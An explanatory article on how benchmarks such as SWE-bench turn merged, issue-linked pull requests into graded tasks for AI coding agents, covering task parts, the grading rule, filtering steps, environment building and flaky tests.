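# Merged, issue-linked pull requests as test tasks for AI coding agents

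## What does a task made from a pull request consist of?

A pull request is a proposed change to a software project, which the people who run the project accept or reject. Since 2023 researchers have used accepted pull requests as test problems for AI coding agents, systems that read, edit and run code on their own. To make a task, researchers pick a change that fixed a reported problem, restore the project to its state just before the change, and give an agent the original report. The agent writes its own fix without seeing the human one. The researchers then run the tests that came with the human fix to check whether the agent's fix works.

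*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) set the pattern with 2,294 tasks from 12 popular Python projects. Models that year solved few of them. Anthropic's Claude 2 solved 4.8%, even when given the files that needed editing. By February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a selection of 500 of these tasks that human reviewers had checked, was 80.9%, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

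### GitHub and testing terms

Many open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and reuse, keep their code on GitHub, a website built on the change-tracking program Git. A repository is a project's folder on GitHub and the history of every file in it. Programmers save their work to the repository as commits. Each commit records a change to one or more files, along with its author and date, and has a unique identifier. Anyone can therefore restore a copy of the project to its state at a given commit, which makes it possible to pose an old problem again years later.

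A patch is a text file that lists, for each file it changes, the lines to remove and the lines to add. A program can apply the patch to a copy of the code.

An issue is a numbered entry in a project's public list of things to discuss or do. GitHub's glossary counts suggested improvements, tasks and questions as issues, and many are bug reports. Anyone can open an issue on a public repository. Somebody who has written a fix then opens a pull request. According to GitHub's *About pull requests*, this contains the proposed changes, a discussion of them and the results of any automated checks. Reviewers can comment on single lines and ask for revisions. If the maintainers, who manage the repository, are satisfied, they merge the pull request, which makes its changes part of the project's code.

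A unit test is a short piece of code that runs part of a program and checks the result. A test for a sorting function might pass in the numbers 3, 1, 2 and check that 1, 2, 3 comes back. Large projects accumulate thousands of such tests, and a programmer who fixes a bug often adds one that would have caught it.

A coding agent is a language model working inside a scaffold, which is software that lets it open files, edit them and run commands. GitHub's Copilot coding agent, for instance, starts work when someone assigns it an issue. It explores the code, makes changes, runs tests and opens a draft pull request. The benchmark's tasks are much the same, except that a human has already closed the issue.

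### The parts of a task instance

A task instance is one benchmark problem. Nearly all of it comes from the record that a single pull request leaves behind.

| Part | Where it comes from | Does the agent get it? |
|---|---|---|
| Repository at the base commit | The project's code just before the pull request's changes | Yes |
| Problem statement | Usually the title and body of the linked issue | Yes |
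| Gold patch | The pull request's changes to everything except test files | No |
| Test patch | The pull request's changes to test files | No |
| Fail-to-pass tests | Tests that fail before the gold patch goes in and pass after it | No |
| Pass-to-pass tests | Tests that pass both before and after the gold patch | Not the list, though many of the tests are already in the repository |
| Working environment | The benchmark's makers build it, with the right versions of Python and other software | Yes, in most agent setups |

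The fail-to-pass tests check that the agent resolved the issue, and the pass-to-pass tests check that it broke nothing else. Task builders identify both sets by running the tests with and without the gold patch, which is the human solution. That solution therefore determines what counts as correct behaviour, although the agent's code need not resemble it.

According to Jimenez and colleagues, the median SWE-bench task has a problem statement of 140 words and a codebase of almost 1,900 files and 400,000 lines. The gold patch changes about 15 lines in a single function, and one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests check the result. A few gold patches are far larger, including one that edits 5,888 lines, and they raise the average to 33 lines. The difficulty of a typical task therefore comes more from finding where to make the change and understanding the surrounding code than from the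 amount of code to write.

Newer benchmarks keep the same parts. *PonyEval* (2026), which covers repairs to programs in the Pony language, defines an instance as a repository, a base commit, an issue description, a gold patch, a test patch and an environment specification. It gives the agent the first three. *UserSWE* (2026) tests agents in multi-turn conversations. Fifty of its tasks each reuse the code, gold patch and test lists of a published task and change only how the agent receives the issue.

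### A small example: django__django-11451

The task's name gives the repository's owner, the repository and the pull request number. Django is a Python framework for building websites, and 850 of SWE-bench's 2,294 tasks come from it. One of its features is authentication, which checks who is logging in to a site. A site can use several authentication backends, each with a different way of checking. The standard one, `ModelBackend`, looks up a username in the site's database and compares passwords.

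On 8 June 2019, the developer Aymeric Augustin (2019) reported a small inefficiency in *ModelBackend.authenticate() shouldn't make a database query when username is None*. When someone logs in through a different backend, `ModelBackend` may receive no username and no password. It still searched the database for a user with an empty username, which no user can have, and then ran the password hasher, a slow function that scrambles a password so that the site doesn't have to store the original. Augustin had noticed the useless query while writing tests for another backend.

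Django keeps its issues in a tracker of its own, outside GitHub, so the "issue" here is ticket 30556 in that tracker. Another contributor accepted it the same day. On 10 June a maintainer closed it as fixed, with pull request 11451 merged. Leaving the tests aside, the pull request added one condition and a `return`:

```python
if username is None or password is None:
    return
```

If either credential is missing, the function stops before it reaches the database.

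The position of these lines matters because some sites identify users by something other than a username, such as an email address. If the username is missing, the function first checks whether it was passed under that other name. The new condition comes after this check and before the database query.

An agent attempting the task gets the Django code as it stood before the fix and the text of the ticket. It does not get the patch or the new test, but this ticket already contains the two lines of the fix, because Augustin proposed the same condition in the report. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, point out that suggested fixes are common in open-source bug reports and regard them as a feature of real work. Still, an agent given the fix has an easier problem than one that has to devise it, so two tasks with equally short gold patches can differ a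 good deal in difficulty.

Debian's *test_auth_backends.py*, a copy of the test file from the later Django 4.2, shows how a machine can check the result. Its `test_authentication_without_credentials` test tries to log in with no username or password, then with only a username, then with only a password. Each attempt must make no database queries and never run the hasher. The old code fails this test, and the repaired code passes it. Three other classes inherit the test, so it runs once for each of three kinds of user account.

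Several of the older tests in the file check behaviour that a careless fix could break. One requires the hasher to run exactly once whether or not the username exists. Django does this deliberately, because if it rejected unknown usernames faster, an attacker could time the responses to learn which accounts are real. Another test checks that a user can log in with an email address.

Three possible answers show how these tests sort good patches from bad ones:

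- An agent adds the condition in the right place, or rearranges the function so that it behaves the same way. All the tests pass, whatever the code looks like.
- An agent goes by the ticket's title, which mentions only the username, and stops the function only when the username is missing. A login attempt with a username and no password still reaches the database, and the new test fails.
- An agent puts the right two lines at the very top of the function, as GPT-5.2 did when OpenAI had it recite this fix from memory. The new test passes, but the function now gives up before it has looked for an email address, and the old email test fails.

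The last patch stops the useless query, as the ticket asks, but it would break any code that passes the function an email address under the name `email` instead of `username`, as the old test does. Without pass-to-pass tests, the patch would count as a success.

### The grading rule

To grade an answer, SWE-bench's software installs a fresh copy of the repository at the base commit, then applies the test patch followed by the agent's patch. It runs the test files that the pull request changed and records the result of each test. An agent resolves the task only if every fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass test passes. A test that is missing from the results counts as failed. Tests that failed even with the gold patch applied do not affect the grade.

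According to the original SWE-bench paper and OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), a solution must pass both the fail-to-pass and the pass-to-pass tests, although the short overview on the SWE-bench website describes only the fail-to-pass tests. There is no partial credit, so on the median task, where 52 tests must pass, an agent that passes 51 scores zero.

A patch can score zero for reasons that have little to do with the quality of the fix. If a patch does not apply to the code, SWE-bench's software tries to repair its formatting, then gives it a zero if it still does not apply. It also gives a zero if the test command fails to run. *PonyEval* reports breakdowns such as a failed machine or an exhausted usage quota separately, so they do not count as failures of the model.

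An agent's score is its resolve rate, the share of tasks it resolves. Claude 2 scored 4.8% in 2023, resolving 110 of 2,294 tasks. The rate depends on both the model and its scaffold, and the scaffold can change it substantially. Brand and Denain cite results of 23% and 33.2% for OpenAI's GPT-4o on SWE-bench Verified with two different scaffolds. A comparison between two models is therefore hard to interpret unless both used the same scaffold.

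The usefulness of a resolve rate depends on three properties of the tasks. Realism is how closely they resemble the work of software engineers. The Django ticket came from a developer with a real complaint, but it requested a two-line change and included the lines to add. Freedom from contamination means that the model did not see the tasks or their solutions in training, which is hard to ensure for a fix that has been public since June 2019. Label quality is how reliably a pass or fail result matches whether the submitted change solves the stated problem. Here it depends on tests that Django's developers wrote to protect their own code, years before anyone used them to grade an AI system.

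## Why must the pull request be merged, linked to an issue and include tests?

SWE-bench accepts a pull request as a candidate task only if maintainers merged it, it resolves an issue, and it changes the project's test files. A program can check all three conditions without anyone reading the code, which mattered because Jimenez and colleagues started from about 90,000 pull requests. A benchmark needs a correct solution, a problem statement written before the solution, and an automatic way to check answers. Merging, linking and test edits are signs that a pull request provides them, though each sign is sometimes wrong.

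### Earlier collections of bugs

Long before language models could write useful code, software researchers were collecting old bug fixes and using them to test automatic repair programs and to predict which files would have bugs next. *PreciseBugCollector* (2023) surveys 20 widely used collections. Researchers built most of them by searching commit messages for words such as "fix" and "bug", and only a few included tests. Without tests, somebody has to read each proposed repair, or compare it with the human one, to decide whether it works.

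Defects4J, a 2014 collection of Java bugs, includes tests. *A Fine-grained Data Set and Analysis of Tangling in Bug Fixing Commits* (Herbold, Trautsch et al., 2020) lists it among the very few collections whose makers manually removed changes unrelated to the bug. A repair program typically gets the faulty code and a failing test, and looks for a change that makes the test pass. SWE-bench withholds that test. *What's in a Benchmark?* (Martinez and Franch, 2026) describes this as closer to a developer's real position, since a developer usually has no such test when a bug report arrives.

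Defects4J defines each problem by a failing test, so it needs no written description, and it does not link its bugs directly to reports. *iFixR* (2019) presents a repair system that starts from the bug report, so the links had to be found by searching commit messages for report numbers. The commits were also checked by hand to set aside "future" tests, which did not yet exist when the report came in. SWE-bench also sets such tests aside in every task.

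Jimenez and colleagues describe language model benchmarks such as HumanEval (2021), the best-known example, as mostly self-contained problems that a few lines of code can solve. Someone writing such a problem can make the description, solution and tests fit each other, so there is no need to search a project's history for evidence that they match. But these problems don't test whether a model can find a fault in a large codebase or avoid breaking existing features.

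### Does merging mean the change is correct?

Unmerged pull requests include abandoned attempts and changes that maintainers judged wrong. Task builders who keep only merged ones let the maintainers, who know the code best, choose the reference solution. They assume that an accepted change does what its author intended.

Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Merged, Not Measured*, using changes that coding agents had written to make software faster. They built the code from before and after each of 30 merged changes to public GitHub projects, then ran the same operation 12 times on each version at each of three workload sizes. A change succeeded if it cut the median running time at the largest size by at least 5%, and by more than chance would explain. If its description claimed a specific speed-up, it had to reach that too. Eighteen changes met this standard. Three made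 the code faster but fell short of the claimed speed-up, and nine brought no significant gain or made the code slower.

The researchers also generated new tests for the lines each fix changed. In 14 of the 30 cases, these tests revealed a change in behaviour that the description did not mention, on inputs that the pull request's own tests did not cover. In one Java library, an agent had replaced a scan through a list of keys with a binary search, which is faster on long lists but only works if the keys are sorted. The new code missed keys inserted in descending order, and the project later had to fix it.

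These numbers do not measure the error rate of merged pull requests in general. Qi and colleagues picked fixes they could build and run in isolation. Ordinary tests do not measure speed, so the maintainers had less evidence for judging these fixes than they would for most bug fixes. In addition, SWE-bench's reference solutions come from human developers, not agents.

Still, a faulty merge is a bigger problem for a benchmark than for the project, which can correct the mistake later. The grading tests must pass with the gold patch, so they cannot expose an error in it. An agent that correctly handles a case the patch missed gets no credit for it, and it fails the task if a test requires the faulty behaviour.

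A merge also does not always mean that a second person looked at the change. In the same study, 306 fixes were merged by the person who had run the agent, 209 of them within an hour. Of these quick merges, 97% have no written comment or review. In one case, the owner of wavesurfer.js, a library for displaying audio, took four minutes to merge a 19-line fix that was supposed to store frequency data so that zooming would not recompute it. The code never stores the data, so it recomputes the frequencies every time it draws from decoded audio.

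Human authors also merge their own pull requests without anyone else's approval. Qi and colleagues looked at 953 human pull requests from the first half of 2025 in five busy repositories. Of those that no second person had approved, 61% were merged anyway, 88% of them by their own author. For a benchmark builder, an approval from someone other than the author is therefore better evidence of review than a merge.

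The merge condition also excludes good work. In the crewAI project, the coding agent Devin proposed deleting two lines that, by its account, fed duplicate results to a language model. Nobody approved the pull request, and Devin closed it for inactivity eight days later. About four weeks after Devin's attempt, a human developer proposed deleting the same two lines and merged the change 14 minutes after opening it. Losing a usable task this way harms a benchmark less than gaining a bad one.

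### Does a link mean that the issue and the change match?

A pull request's author usually writes its description already knowing the solution. An issue normally comes from someone who has the problem and is waiting for a fix, so it makes a fairer task description for an agent. Issues can still contain hints, as the Django ticket with its two ready-made lines did.

Requiring a link excludes fixes that nobody connected to a report. *Fair and Balanced?* (Bird, Bachmann and colleagues, 2009) measured how many fixes this leaves out. The projects studied kept code and bug reports in separate systems, and developers connected the two by typing a bug number into the commit message. The researchers searched the messages for these numbers and checked each match against the bug database.

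| Project | Fixed bugs | Linked to a commit | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| NetBeans | 68,299 | 37,498 | 55% |
| Apache web server | 1,383 | 686 | 50% |
| Gnome | 117,021 | 45,527 | 39% |
| Eclipse | 113,877 | 34,914 | 31% |
| OpenOffice | 33,924 | 2,754 | 8% |

Links were missing more often for severe bugs. In the Apache project, developers had linked 63% of the fixed bugs they rated minor, but only 15% of the "blockers", which stop people from using a function at all. Eclipse and Gnome showed the same tendency. Linked fixes also tended to come from more experienced people. In Eclipse, the median linked bug was closed by someone with 457 earlier fixes, compared with 188 for all fixed bugs.

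Better record-keeping seems to remove some of this bias. Nguyen, Adams and Hassan (2010), in *A Case Study of Bias in Bug-Fix Datasets*, repeated the analysis on IBM's Jazz project, where developers had to name an issue whenever they submitted a change. There, 82% of 13,367 fixed issues had links, and the bias towards minor bugs disappeared, but the bias towards experienced developers remained. This is only one project, but it suggests that some of the bias comes from how people divide up the work, which no rule about links will change.

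Most projects on GitHub keep issues and code in one place, which makes linking easier than it was in 2009. But Django, the largest source of SWE-bench tasks, still uses a separate issue tracker. If fixes for severe bugs are still linked less often in projects like Django, a benchmark built from linked fixes contains a smaller share of severe bugs than maintainers deal with.

A link can also connect a change to an issue that describes something else. In *It's Not a Bug, It's a Feature*, Herzig, Just and Zeller (2013) read 7,401 resolved reports from five Java projects, along with the discussions and, where necessary, the code. They found that 33.8% of the reports filed as bugs were about something else, such as new features, documentation or tidying up code. Across all report types, 42.6% had the wrong label.

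Wrong labels do little harm to SWE-bench, which accepts feature requests as well as bugs, but some individual cases are more worrying. One report to Tomcat, a Java web server, came with a patch that added a new programming interface. A maintainer rejected both the patch and the idea in the comments, then reorganised an existing class to meet the need another way. An agent that received the report without the comments might well build the rejected interface, and its code could then fail tests written for the reorganised class. In another Tomcat report, a user complained that the server ignored a setting, and the fix only corrected the spelling of the setting's name in the documentation. The requirement for tests would probably exclude this pull request, because there is no new behaviour to test.

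A change that addresses an issue may also do other things, in which case researchers call it tangled. For example, a developer fixing a bug might also rename some variables and add a small feature, then submit everything together. In 2013, Herzig and Zeller's *The Impact of Tangled Code Changes* reported that up to 15% of the bug fixes in five Java projects were tangled. A longer version, *The impact of tangled code changes on defect prediction models*, gives a range of 7% to 20%.

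The true share of tangled bug fixes could be much higher. Herbold and colleagues point out that Herzig and Zeller could not tell whether 2,498 of their 3,047 bug fixes were tangled. Of the 549 they could classify, 298 were tangled, though those 549 may have been the easy cases.

Herbold and colleagues recruited dozens of researchers to label every changed line in the fixes for 2,328 Java bugs, with four people labelling each line. Only 17% to 32% of all the changes helped to correct the bug, though much of the rest was tests and documentation, which belong with a good fix. In production code, the part that users run, 66% to 87% of the changes helped. The production-code figure is the better guide to a gold patch, since task builders take the test files out.

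A tangled change is often harmless, because an agent does not have to reproduce the unrelated part of the gold patch. But if the pull request's tests also check the unrelated part, the agent fails for leaving out something that isn't in the issue.

### Does editing a test file mean there is a new check?

The test requirement makes automatic grading possible. Jimenez and colleagues say only that a change to the test files indicates that the contributor "likely" added tests to check whether the issue was resolved.

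Many bug fixes come without tests. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2017 study of 61 Java projects by Levin and Yehudai. In half of the projects, fewer than a quarter of the bug-fixing commits touched a test. The 2026 paper also examined 114,134 merged Java pull requests from 2025 and early 2026, and about 60% of them changed test code. That figure covers every kind of change, not just bug fixes, so comparing it with the earlier one does not show that testing habits have improved. Requiring tests still excludes a large share of real work, and it favours projects that insist on them.

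A pull request that changes a test file may add, alter or delete tests. Qi and colleagues classified 472 agent-written speed fixes that included test changes. A quarter only modified existing test cases, and three fixes removed some. In 30%, at least part of the test change only adapted old tests to the new code, for instance by updating a name.

New tests may also not test what changed. Qi and colleagues ran the pull requests' own tests on the code from before the fix. In 17 of the 28 cases where the tests would run, they all passed, so they could not distinguish the fixed code from the original. One pull request to the build tool Rsbuild added a speed test that allowed a function 100 milliseconds to process 100 file paths. The old code already did this in about 41 microseconds, so the function could have become 2,000 times slower without failing the test.

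SWE-bench guards against this by dropping any candidate that has no fail-to-pass test. The Rsbuild test passes with or without the fix, so a candidate with only that test would be dropped.

However, running the tests cannot show whether they check the right thing. In the programming language Mochi, an agent sped up the interpreter by giving it specialised instructions for different types of number. The only test change was to six files of expected output, where `Add` became `AddInt` and so on. Tests that compare the interpreter's output with those files should fail on the old code and pass on the new, as SWE-bench requires. But they check the names of the instructions, not how fast the program runs. An agent that found an equally good speed-up but named its instructions differently would fail.

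### What the test condition costs

Jimenez and colleagues could drop the test requirement when they trained their own models, called SWE-Llama. They trained the models to produce the human patch when given an issue and the relevant code, so there was no output to grade with tests.

SWE-bench describes a separate training set, for which pull requests did not have to include tests. It contains about 19,000 pairs of issues and pull requests from 37 Python repositories, none of which appear in the benchmark. That is about 510 pairs per repository, compared with about 190 in the benchmark. Dropping the test requirement explains only part of the difference, because a benchmark candidate must also install and run, and have at least one test that fails before the pull request is applied and passes afterward.

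Jimenez and colleagues removed examples longer than 30,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) from the extra data, which left about 10,000 examples for training. The larger SWE-Llama model trained on them solved 4.0% of the benchmark when given the files that needed editing, close to Claude 2's 4.8%.

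## How is a pull request turned into a checked, runnable task?

A pull request that meets all three conditions is only a candidate task. The benchmark's builders then try to install the old code and run its tests, and most candidates fail at this step. In SWE-bench, about one in five passed.

### The SWE-bench procedure

The appendix by Jimenez and colleagues is detailed enough to restate as an algorithm:

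1. **Find the issue.** A script reads the pull request's title, description and commit messages, strips out hidden comments, and looks for a # sign followed by a number, as in "fixes #24". The number counts as a link if the word before it suggests a solution, such as "fixes", "closes" or "resolves".
2. **Assemble the problem statement.** The script downloads each linked issue and joins its title and body. If there are several issues, it puts one after another.
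3. **Split the change.** Edits to files with a word such as "test" or "testing" in their path go into the test patch. All other edits go into the gold patch.
4. **Check out the base commit** in a copy of the repository.
5. **Install** the project in an environment prepared for that version.
6. **Apply the test patch, run the test files it touches** and save the log.
7. **Apply the gold patch, run the same files again** and save a second log.
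8. **Compare the logs.** A program converts each log into a list of tests marked pass or fail. The candidate needs at least one fail-to-pass test.

A candidate drops out if any of steps 4 to 7 fails, or if the first log contains certain errors that suggest an unfair test.

In the Django example, comparing the logs is enough to mark the new test as fail-to-pass and the older email test as pass-to-pass, so sorting them requires no knowledge of Django.

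Comments posted before the pull request's first commit go into a separate hints field, which the models in the original experiments did not see. Later comments are more likely to reveal the solution, since people may be discussing the finished fix.

Some later benchmarks run more tests. *Multi-SWE-bench* (2025), a ByteDance benchmark covering seven languages other than Python, runs each project's full test suite and adds a run at the base commit, before any patch is applied. The extra run shows how each test behaved before the pull request changed the test files. The builders discard a pull request if any test passes with the test patch alone but fails once the fix is added, since the fix may have broken something.

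### Errors in links, patches and logs

The search for links is crude enough that "Partly fixes #24" counts as one, although a partial fix may leave out half of what the issue asks for. In *SWE-bench Goes Live!*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2025) consider this kind of text matching brittle and add rules from another project to find matching issues and pull requests more reliably.

Splitting a change by file path can also go wrong. Some projects ship modules that help users test their own programs, and a fix to such a module would go into the test patch because of its name. The first run would then already include the fix, so the new test would pass and the candidate would be rejected. In languages such as Rust, programmers often write tests inside the production file, so the tests go into the gold patch. Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues (2026) flag these cases in *SWE-rebench V2*, a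 collection of tasks in 20 languages. In *Robo-SWE*, a benchmark for robot software, Haratian, Ansari and colleagues (2026) separate tests from other code by content instead of file name.

The code change taken from a pull request may include other people's work, because colleagues keep merging changes into the main branch while a developer works on a separate one. According to Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-rebench*, an earlier collection of Python tasks, SWE-bench compared the code at the start of the separate branch with the code after the merge. That comparison can pick up unrelated changes and their tests. They say that `sympy__sympy-14821`, a task from the algebra package SymPy, was left out of SWE-bench Verified for this reason. Where possible, their own pipeline compares the start of the branch with its last commit.

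The base commit that GitHub records for a pull request can be the wrong starting point for a task. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open language models, found that it differed from the commit the change was written against in about 15% of pull requests. Its pipeline instead uses the last commit that the pull request's branch and the target branch have in common.

Errors in the programs that read the logs have affected more tasks. *UTBoost* (2025) describes a Django task in which SWE-bench's log reader missed 55 pass-to-pass tests. With an improved reader, the researchers changed the test lists of 271 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and of 164 of the 300 in SWE-bench Lite, a smaller selection meant for cheaper evaluation. If the test for a feature is missing from the list, an agent can break that feature and still pass the task.

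### The import-error rule

Suppose a user opens an issue requesting a way to read dates in a new format. The human author adds a function called `parse_iso_date`, and the new tests import it by that name. The name isn't in the issue, so an agent might call its function `read_date` and fail the tests even if the function works.

In the first run, a test that imports a function the pull request has not yet added fails with an `ImportError`. If the test looks for the missing name on an existing object, it fails with an `AttributeError`. Jimenez and colleagues discard every candidate whose first log contains either error. They reason that even a human developer might be unable to guess the name.

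The rule also removes some good tasks. If an issue reports an import error as the bug, the error in the first log is what the fix should remove. The rule probably also excludes more feature requests than bug fixes, since new features tend to add new functions. For these reasons, Badertdinov and colleagues keep such tasks in SWE-rebench, record the error in each task's data, and apply the rule only to the 294 tasks they use to compare models.

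The rule also misses some bad tasks. For some repositories, SWE-bench ran the tests with a setting that leaves error details out of the log, so the check can miss an import error. The rule also doesn't cover the `TypeError` produced when a test passes a new argument to an existing function, even though the agent has to guess a name here too.

Compiled languages make the problem harder. A C++ or Rust test that calls a missing function does not compile, so it never runs, and other tests in the same file may not run either. Benchmark builders disagree about what to do with these tests:

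- Haratian and colleagues do not count a test as failing unless it compiles before the fix. This rule alone cost them 96 candidates from projects built on ROS 2, a widely used set of tools for robot software. An automated check still found 26 tasks, out of 236, whose tests use a name that the issue does not mention.
- Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RepoLaunch*, accept tests that were skipped or did not run before the fix, as long as they pass afterwards.
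- *Multi-SWE-bench* requires at least one test that actually fails before the fix, but its published figures do not fit that rule. For 25 tasks from the Rust project Tokio, the average number of tests that fail and then pass is 0.0. An average of 287 tests per task had no result before the fix and passed after it.

Accepting tests that did not run yields more tasks, especially in compiled languages, but some of those tasks require the agent to guess a name.

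### From 93,139 pull requests to 2,294 tasks

Jimenez and colleagues collected 93,139 pull requests. Of these, 11,407 (12%) met the conditions on merging, issue links and test files and became candidates. After installation, test runs and log checks, 2,294 remained, or 20% of the candidates and 2.5% of the original pull requests.

| Repository | Pull requests | Candidates | Tasks | Share of candidates kept |
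|---|---|---|---|---|
| requests | 2,344 | 84 | 44 | 52% |
| django | 16,914 | 2,880 | 850 | 30% |
| sphinx | 4,931 | 645 | 187 | 29% |
| sympy | 11,928 | 1,897 | 386 | 20% |
| scikit-learn | 15,159 | 1,169 | 229 | 20% |
| matplotlib | 16,545 | 1,057 | 184 | 17% |
| pytest | 5,147 | 750 | 119 | 16% |
| xarray | 3,416 | 812 | 110 | 14% |
| seaborn | 1,004 | 203 | 22 | 11% |
| flask | 2,434 | 107 | 11 | 10% |
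| astropy | 9,469 | 1,016 | 95 | 9% |
| pylint | 3,848 | 787 | 57 | 7% |
| **Total** | **93,139** | **11,407** | **2,294** | **20%** |

The paper's text says that validation "generally removes half" of the candidates, but its table shows a loss of four fifths, and only the requests repository kept as many as half. The figure in the text may cover only the candidates lost while installing the code and running the tests, since the paper describes the log checks afterwards. If so, about 5,700 candidates reached the log checks, which removed about 3,400. The paper gives no count between the two stages, so it is safer to rely on the table.

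Running the code also changes the mix of projects. Django supplied 25% of the candidates and 37% of the finished tasks, while the share from astropy, an astronomy package, fell from 9% to 4%. Ease of installation may explain part of this, because Django is written almost entirely in Python, whereas astropy includes C code that has to be compiled. But pylint, which checks Python code for mistakes, is also mostly Python, and it lost the largest share of its candidates. Those candidates may have failed for other reasons, such as a lack of fail-to-pass tests.

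### Why is old code hard to install?

Most programs rely on packages that other people wrote, and those packages rely on others. Many Python projects list the packages they need without specifying versions, so Python's installer, pip, fetches the newest version it can find. A project from 2019 may therefore receive a package from 2025 whose functions have changed, causing the project's tests to fail even though its own code hasn't changed. Zhang and colleagues call this "dependency version drift".

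The Python version also has to be right, and some packages need other software, such as a C compiler. Sometimes a package disappears. Haratian and colleagues had to withdraw a finished task because it depended on a nightly build (an automatic daily release) that its publisher had since retired.

Jimenez and colleagues tried several ways of grouping tasks into environments. One environment per task gave the best chance of a working installation but took too much manual work. One per repository was too coarse, because older versions needed different packages. They settled on one per release version. For each release, they took the latest task, read the project's installation guides, and worked out by hand which Python version, packages and commands the task needed.

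This still left some tasks broken, so that no agent could solve them, however good its patch. *Beyond Final Code* (2025), a study of eight coding agents, found that on each of three astropy tasks, all eight failed for the same technical reason. In one task, the agents' patches passed every test but were marked as unresolved. In the other two, the tests could not be set up or collected.

Manual work also limits the size of a benchmark. According to Zhang and colleagues, SWE-Gym, a set of 2,438 Python tasks from 11 repositories, took over 200 hours of manual work.

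For SWE-rebench, Badertdinov and colleagues kept the grouping by version but used a language model to work out the installation steps. The model picks out the files likely to contain installation instructions, writes up to three recipes, and uses the error messages to correct any that fail. Once an installation works, the pipeline records the exact version of every package so that others can rebuild it. The method produced a working recipe for at least one task in 31% of the repositories.

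### RepoLaunch

Zhang and colleagues built an agent called RepoLaunch for SWE-bench-Live, a benchmark they designed to add new tasks every month. RepoLaunch creates a separate environment for each task, which Jimenez and colleagues had found too laborious to do by hand. It saves each environment as a Docker image, a copy of a small Linux system with the project and all its packages installed, so anyone who later runs the task does not have to install them again.

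The first version works in five steps:

1. A language model looks through the list of files for those that explain how to set the project up, such as the README and the settings for automated tests.
2. It chooses a starting image with a suitable version of Python.
3. A setup agent types commands, reads the output and tries again until the project's tests run. It can search the web for help with errors.
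4. A second agent writes a test command that reports each test separately, runs it, and sends the work back if too many tests fail.
5. The software saves the finished system as an image.

To handle version drift, Zhang and colleagues put a filter between pip and the public package index. The filter hides every version released after the base commit, so pip installs what a developer could have installed at the time. They call it a "time machine" and report that it significantly improves the success rate, though they give no figure. The filter covers only packages that pip installs.

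The second agent may accept an environment in which a few tests fail. This is practical because many projects already have some failing tests, but it can weaken the grading. A test that fails because of a missing package fails both before and after the gold patch, so it is left off the pass-to-pass list, and an agent can break that part of the program unnoticed. The problem seems to be uncommon. Li and colleagues inspected 100 environments that a later version of RepoLaunch had approved and found two incomplete ones, both of which a later stage of the software had caught.

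That later version handles nine languages and runs on Windows. It writes the commands that rebuild the project after an edit, which compiled languages need, and a program that reads the test log. Each task costs about $1.70 on average. Projects that need only one command cost around $0.15, but about a third of these seemingly simple cases still run into errors, so Li and colleagues use the agent for all of them.

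RepoLaunch's success rate also depends on the underlying model. On 152 tasks from existing benchmarks, it built about 80% of the environments with GPT-5 and 91% with Claude Sonnet 5. Some of the failures occurred because Li and colleagues stopped any command after 30 minutes, and large projects can take longer to build.

### Tests that change their results

A flaky test sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code. It may depend on timing, random numbers or a website that is briefly down. If a flaky test fails in the first run and passes in the second, it looks like a fail-to-pass test, even though the fix didn't affect it. A flaky test on the pass-to-pass list can also fail by chance when the patch is correct.

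The published SWE-bench procedure runs the tests once before applying the gold patch and once after, so it cannot detect either problem. Newer pipelines repeat the runs. SWE-bench-Live keeps only tasks whose results agree every time. For SWE-rebench V2, Badertdinov and colleagues ran each task three times, which led them to remove 970 of 33,049 tasks (3%). Haratian and colleagues repeat each run two or three times. In their ROS 2 tasks, they drop only the flaky test if a stable fail-to-pass test remains. In the other projects, they reject the whole task after a single unstable result.

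Running each test a few times catches only the flakiest ones. A test that fails one time in 20 has an 86% chance of passing three runs in a row. *Evaluating Shaker for Flaky Test Detection in Python Projects* (2026) took 137 tests that an earlier study had identified as flaky and ran them on different machines, using both plain repeats and a tool that puts the computer under stress. Only 62, or 45%, gave inconsistent results. Another 61 passed every time, in up to 100 runs each. A test can therefore look stable on the builders' computer and be flaky on someone else's.

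Whether a fix passes its tests can depend on how busy the computer is. When Haratian and colleagues graded 14 tasks at once on a machine with 12 processor cores, the developers' own fix failed on 15 of the ROS 2 tasks. Eleven of those passed when the machine was less busy. They now grade at most three ROS 2 tasks at a time on such a machine. A laboratory that ran more at once to save time could lower its model's score.

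Some builders also repeat the installation or the tests. *Longtail-SWE* (2026), which covers less common programming languages, installs and tests each project again from scratch in a clean system, then once more in the finished image. Haratian and colleagues checked their tasks again after packaging them, requiring the tests to pass with the developers' fix and fail on the unchanged code. The fix no longer passed in four tasks, and the unchanged code passed in two.

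### Pipelines for many languages

SWE-rebench V2 shows how these losses add up at large scale. Badertdinov and colleagues built it mainly to train agents, which takes far more tasks than testing them.

| Stage | Pull requests left | Repositories left |
|---|---|---|
| All collected | 29,511,758 | 145,306 |
| Changes tests | 8,593,722 | 101,958 |
| Also linked to an issue | 805,598 | 50,797 |
| Repository meets minimum standards | 583,809 | 21,692 |
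| Installs, with a fail-to-pass test | 41,349 | 4,006 |
| Issue text is clear enough | 33,049 | 3,701 |
| Same results in three runs | 32,079 | 3,617 |

About one pull request in 920 became a task. Of those that passed the checks made without running code, 93% were dropped because they lacked a working installation or a fail-to-pass test.

Much of that loss comes from a decision to save money. The setup agent works on each repository once, using the code from the most recent task, and the pipeline reuses the resulting instructions for the repository's other tasks, though older tasks may need different instructions. The agent also gets only one attempt, and it succeeds for about 20% of repositories.

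Badertdinov and colleagues measured how much extra attempts help, using 103 tasks from different repositories for which people had already written working installation instructions. The agent succeeded if its environment produced exactly the same fail-to-pass tests as the one built from the human instructions. The best version of the agent succeeded on 27% of the tasks with one attempt and 63% with ten. A simpler method, in which a language model follows a fixed sequence of steps, succeeded on only 12% and 16%. Many of the discarded repositories could therefore probably be installed with more attempts. Common causes of failure included the wrong version of a compiler or other tool, missing system software, and packages that require a password.

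The setup agent cost about $1,900 for all 21,692 repositories. Checking the tasks took much more computing, with 583,809 Docker builds and about 26,400 hours of machine time. The finished images fill 26 terabytes.

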